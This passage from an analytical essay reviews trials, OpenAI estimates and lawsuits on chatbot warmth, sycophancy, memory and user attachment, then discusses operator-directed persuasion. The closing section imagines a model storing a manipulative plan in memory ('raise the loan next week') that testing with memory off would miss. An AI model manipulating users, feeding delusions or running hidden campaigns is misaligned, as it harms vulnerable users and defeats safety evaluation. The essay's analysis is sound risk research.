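*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about cause because it randomised how the chatbot behaved. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used steering to make some versions act warmly and encourage a relationship, and others act formal and distant. They also randomised whether the conversations were emotional or political, and whether the model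 had access to the person's earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The warm versions increased attachment. Compared with people who had distant versions, people who had warm ones felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, about 10 points better understood, and about 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. But they liked the warm versions less over time. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

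Among participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a distant one produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was near that level.

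The evidence on actions is thinner. At the end of the month, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to the AI, though it took extra time. People who had only one conversation were much less likely to do so. Saying goodbye is a much smaller act than giving a chatbot money or changing a vote.

The next table compares the effect of warmth with the effect of memory in the same trial.

| Outcome | Warm version instead of distant | Memory of earlier chats |
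|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI seemed | 7.4 points higher | No effect |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Seeing the AI as more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 points higher | 3.0 points higher |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | 11.0 points higher | 4.5 points higher |

A month with a warm version also raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. This supports the premise that lasting influence needs repetition, but it counts against the premise that only an autonomous AI can provide the repetition, because the researchers set the schedule and the participants kept to it.

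### Memory matters less than one might expect

The trials mostly haven't found that people grow closer to a chatbot that remembers them. Participants in the British trial noticed the memory, rating how much the AI remembered at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without it, but Kirk and colleagues found that memory mostly had no effect. One reason may be that warmth makes people feel known. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with warm versions rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did.

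Google DeepMind tested this more directly in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot started fresh each day. Another group's had a running summary of earlier sessions in its system prompt, and a third group's used a profile from a long questionnaire. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate.

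Memory may have had some smaller effects. The number of personal details people shared rose by about 0.25 per session with memory, compared with 0.16 without it. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, people whose chatbot had memory also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from a large set of exploratory analyses, so they could be due to chance. People with the memory version initially reported being less willing to take its advice. Memory can't have caused this, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the added instructions about personalising replies may have been responsible.

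In a three-week study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to use none (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). The software reset the chat history each time, so the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. Even so, people with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others.

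The simplest explanation for these results is that users remember their earlier conversations. Someone who felt better after talking to a chatbot on Monday still remembers that on Wednesday, even if the chatbot has no record of the conversation. The chatbot's stored memory is therefore only one source of continuity, and apparently a minor one over a few weeks.

Memory can also annoy people. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a stress-management chatbot that remembered readings from a wearable ring. About 41% of the people who had this feature praised it, but their messages contained no fewer words of distress than those of people without it. One user complained that the chatbot called their sleep bad when they had slept well.

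These trials lasted a month at most, which may be too short to show the effect of memory. A companion has little to remember after five days, but one that has a record of three years of someone's life might be much harder to give up.

### How many users show signs of trouble

Most people in trials are fairly healthy volunteers, so trials reveal less about severe cases than companies can see. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people with a potentially unhealthy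 attachment and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI acknowledges that rare conditions are hard to count. If its system detected 90% of real cases of emotional attachment but wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, a measured share of 0.15% would mean a true share of about 0.06%, or 450,000 people instead of 1.2 million. A system that flagged too few users would produce an undercount. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to such users agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that there is considerable room for judgement.

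The weekly figures also don't measure how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share for emotional attachment could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people appear every week, to 7.8%, if they are different each week. The figure for psychosis and mania leaves out people who have an isolated delusion, which OpenAI treats as a less severe sign. In its May 2026 account of the safety notes, OpenAI called the dangerous cases uncommon but gave no new percentages.

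OpenAI's estimates cover only extreme emotional use. In the British trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. These numbers don't show that chatbots caused any harm, since people with psychosis use chatbots too.

### A lawsuit over delusions

Lawsuits describe individual harm in more detail, but only from the plaintiff's side. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports on a suit in San Francisco by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he tried to kill himself. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* appears to cover the same suit. It reports the plaintiff's claims that ChatGPT drove him deeper into the intense delusions he shared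 with it and encouraged the attempt, and that better safeguards would have prevented this.

These are allegations, but OpenAI has acknowledged several facts that make them plausible. The company admitted that its April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. It has also said that its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the October 2025 GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the comparison doesn't show how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use.

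None of this establishes what happened to the man in San Francisco. Bipolar disorder causes mania and suicide attempts in people who have never used a chatbot. To judge the claim, a court would want to see the full conversations and know whether ChatGPT's memory was on and how his illness had developed before he began using ChatGPT. It would also need to consider whether a different response would have changed the outcome.

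The test for judging cases still applies to his account. Nobody is said to have planned his conversations with ChatGPT, which took their direction from his own delusions. He kept the exchange going by returning to ChatGPT for more replies, though stored memory may have helped. If his account is right, the harm was severe, and an autonomy threshold would not have flagged it.

### Vulnerable users, null results and benefits

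Defenders of chatbots can make a strong case that these products attract people who are already in trouble. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, close to the world average, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT beforehand.

It is also hard to tell cause from effect in surveys. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that people who use companions more have smaller social networks, but couldn't establish which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people, but loneliness alone could produce this pattern. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, suggests that the same system intensifies whatever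 emotional state a user brings to it.

Even when a user was already ill, a chatbot that makes the illness much worse has done harm. Some plaintiffs also don't claim a prior illness. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a suit in which parents in North Carolina allege that Google's Gemini led their previously healthy 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession.

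The null results on wellbeing are reassuring about the typical user but are weak evidence about rare cases. Suppose a warm chatbot lowers the emotional health of one user in a thousand by two standard deviations and affects nobody else. Among 800 million users, it would seriously harm 800,000 people, but average emotional health would fall by only 0.002 standard deviations. The British trial could rule out only average effects larger than about 0.05 standard deviations, and even if all 2,028 participants had used a warm version, only about two would have been harmed this way.

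Companions also have benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In one survey, 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. In the six-week wellbeing trial, the app improved positive moods and reduced loneliness but did not reduce negative moods. The features that keep people attached to a harmful companion could also keep them using a helpful one. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) concludes from similarly mixed findings that the effects depend on users' circumstances and how they use these products.

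### Harm without a direction

Much of this may not be influence in the usual sense, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever delusion a user has isn't steering anyone towards a particular belief.

Some effects have even less to do with persuasion. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, while software blocked their access. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Because the researchers decided how long each person stopped, prior differences between users can't easily explain this. The effect was small, and broader wellbeing didn't change. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some explained that without it they asked friends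 or colleagues for help, so ChatGPT had apparently replaced some human contact just by being useful.

Undirected harm can still kill someone, but it can't swing an election or persuade an official to remove a safeguard. It also falls outside some companies' definitions of harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework defines it as strategic distortion of behaviour, which excludes an accidental spiral between a sick user and an agreeable chatbot. OpenAI covers such cases elsewhere. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests don't depend on how autonomous a model is, which is sensible because the models involved in these harms had little autonomy.

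### When a company or operator supplies the aim

A company that optimises its product for engagement gives it an aim, even if that aim is only to bring the user back. Eight American states accuse OpenAI of something like this in lawsuits filed in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company works to manipulate users and make them dependent. The suits are mainly about allegedly false safety claims, and the accusation about OpenAI's motives is unproven.

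Optimising for engagement would probably favour these traits, whatever OpenAI intended. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Short tests would also exaggerate the value of warmth, since its appeal in the British trial shrank from 11 points to 4 over a month. A company that compares versions for one day might therefore choose a warmer chatbot than it would after four weeks.

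Such testing provides adaptation, one of the five functions of a campaign. Software can try fifty styles of greeting, measure how many people come back after each, and keep the most successful one, without the model planning anything. If people return more often when a chatbot tells them that their friends don't understand them, the testing could select for that message even if nobody wrote it.

The owner of a companion app could also influence users deliberately, for example by adding one line to every persona's instructions that asks it to speak well of a certain politician when the subject comes up. The persona would already have the user's attention, which the campaign chatbots in Wisconsin mostly failed to get. Memory would help by recording the user's opinions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found that, when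 1,000 people each discussed a topic with an AI for a few minutes, they rated it as more trustworthy and more persuasive if it shared their opinion. A persona could agree with a user about nine things to build trust, then disagree about the tenth. Whether this would work is a guess, because people can rate an AI as persuasive without changing their minds.

Repetition would also deal with fading. If each conversation moves someone by s points and a share k of the effect remains by the next one, the total approaches

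s / (1 − k)

The British political experiments found a shift of about 9 points, of which roughly 39% remained after a month. With one such conversation a month, the total shift would level off at about 15 points. This is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, even though the user will have heard the arguments before. Still, the operator would need only a standing instruction and a user who keeps coming back, not an AI that plans a year ahead.

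### Remembering is not planning

A memory feature can retain information about a user without an autonomous agent, but it doesn't supply a plan for using that information. An AI companion could hold complete notes on a civil servant's ambitions, debts and quarrels and use them only to recommend restaurants. Persuading that person to make a particular decision would still take planning and adaptation, which a human operator could supply using the notes.

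The notes could also hold the model's own plan. Suppose a model ends a conversation by saving the line "she trusts me about money now; raise the loan next week". The next copy to read the note could act on it and write another. Each reply would still be a short task, but the system as a whole would have long-horizon autonomy. A defender of the coupling claim would be right to count this as an autonomous campaign.

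An autonomy threshold might not catch this behaviour. A company that tests the model with the product's memory switched off might never see it. To see it, the company would have to test the whole product over several weeks of conversation with people. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as a way to learn users' preferences, projects and constraints. Because that memory is meant to record users' goals rather than goals ChatGPT has for them, a plan to influence them is less likely to arise by accident, but the same storage could hold one.
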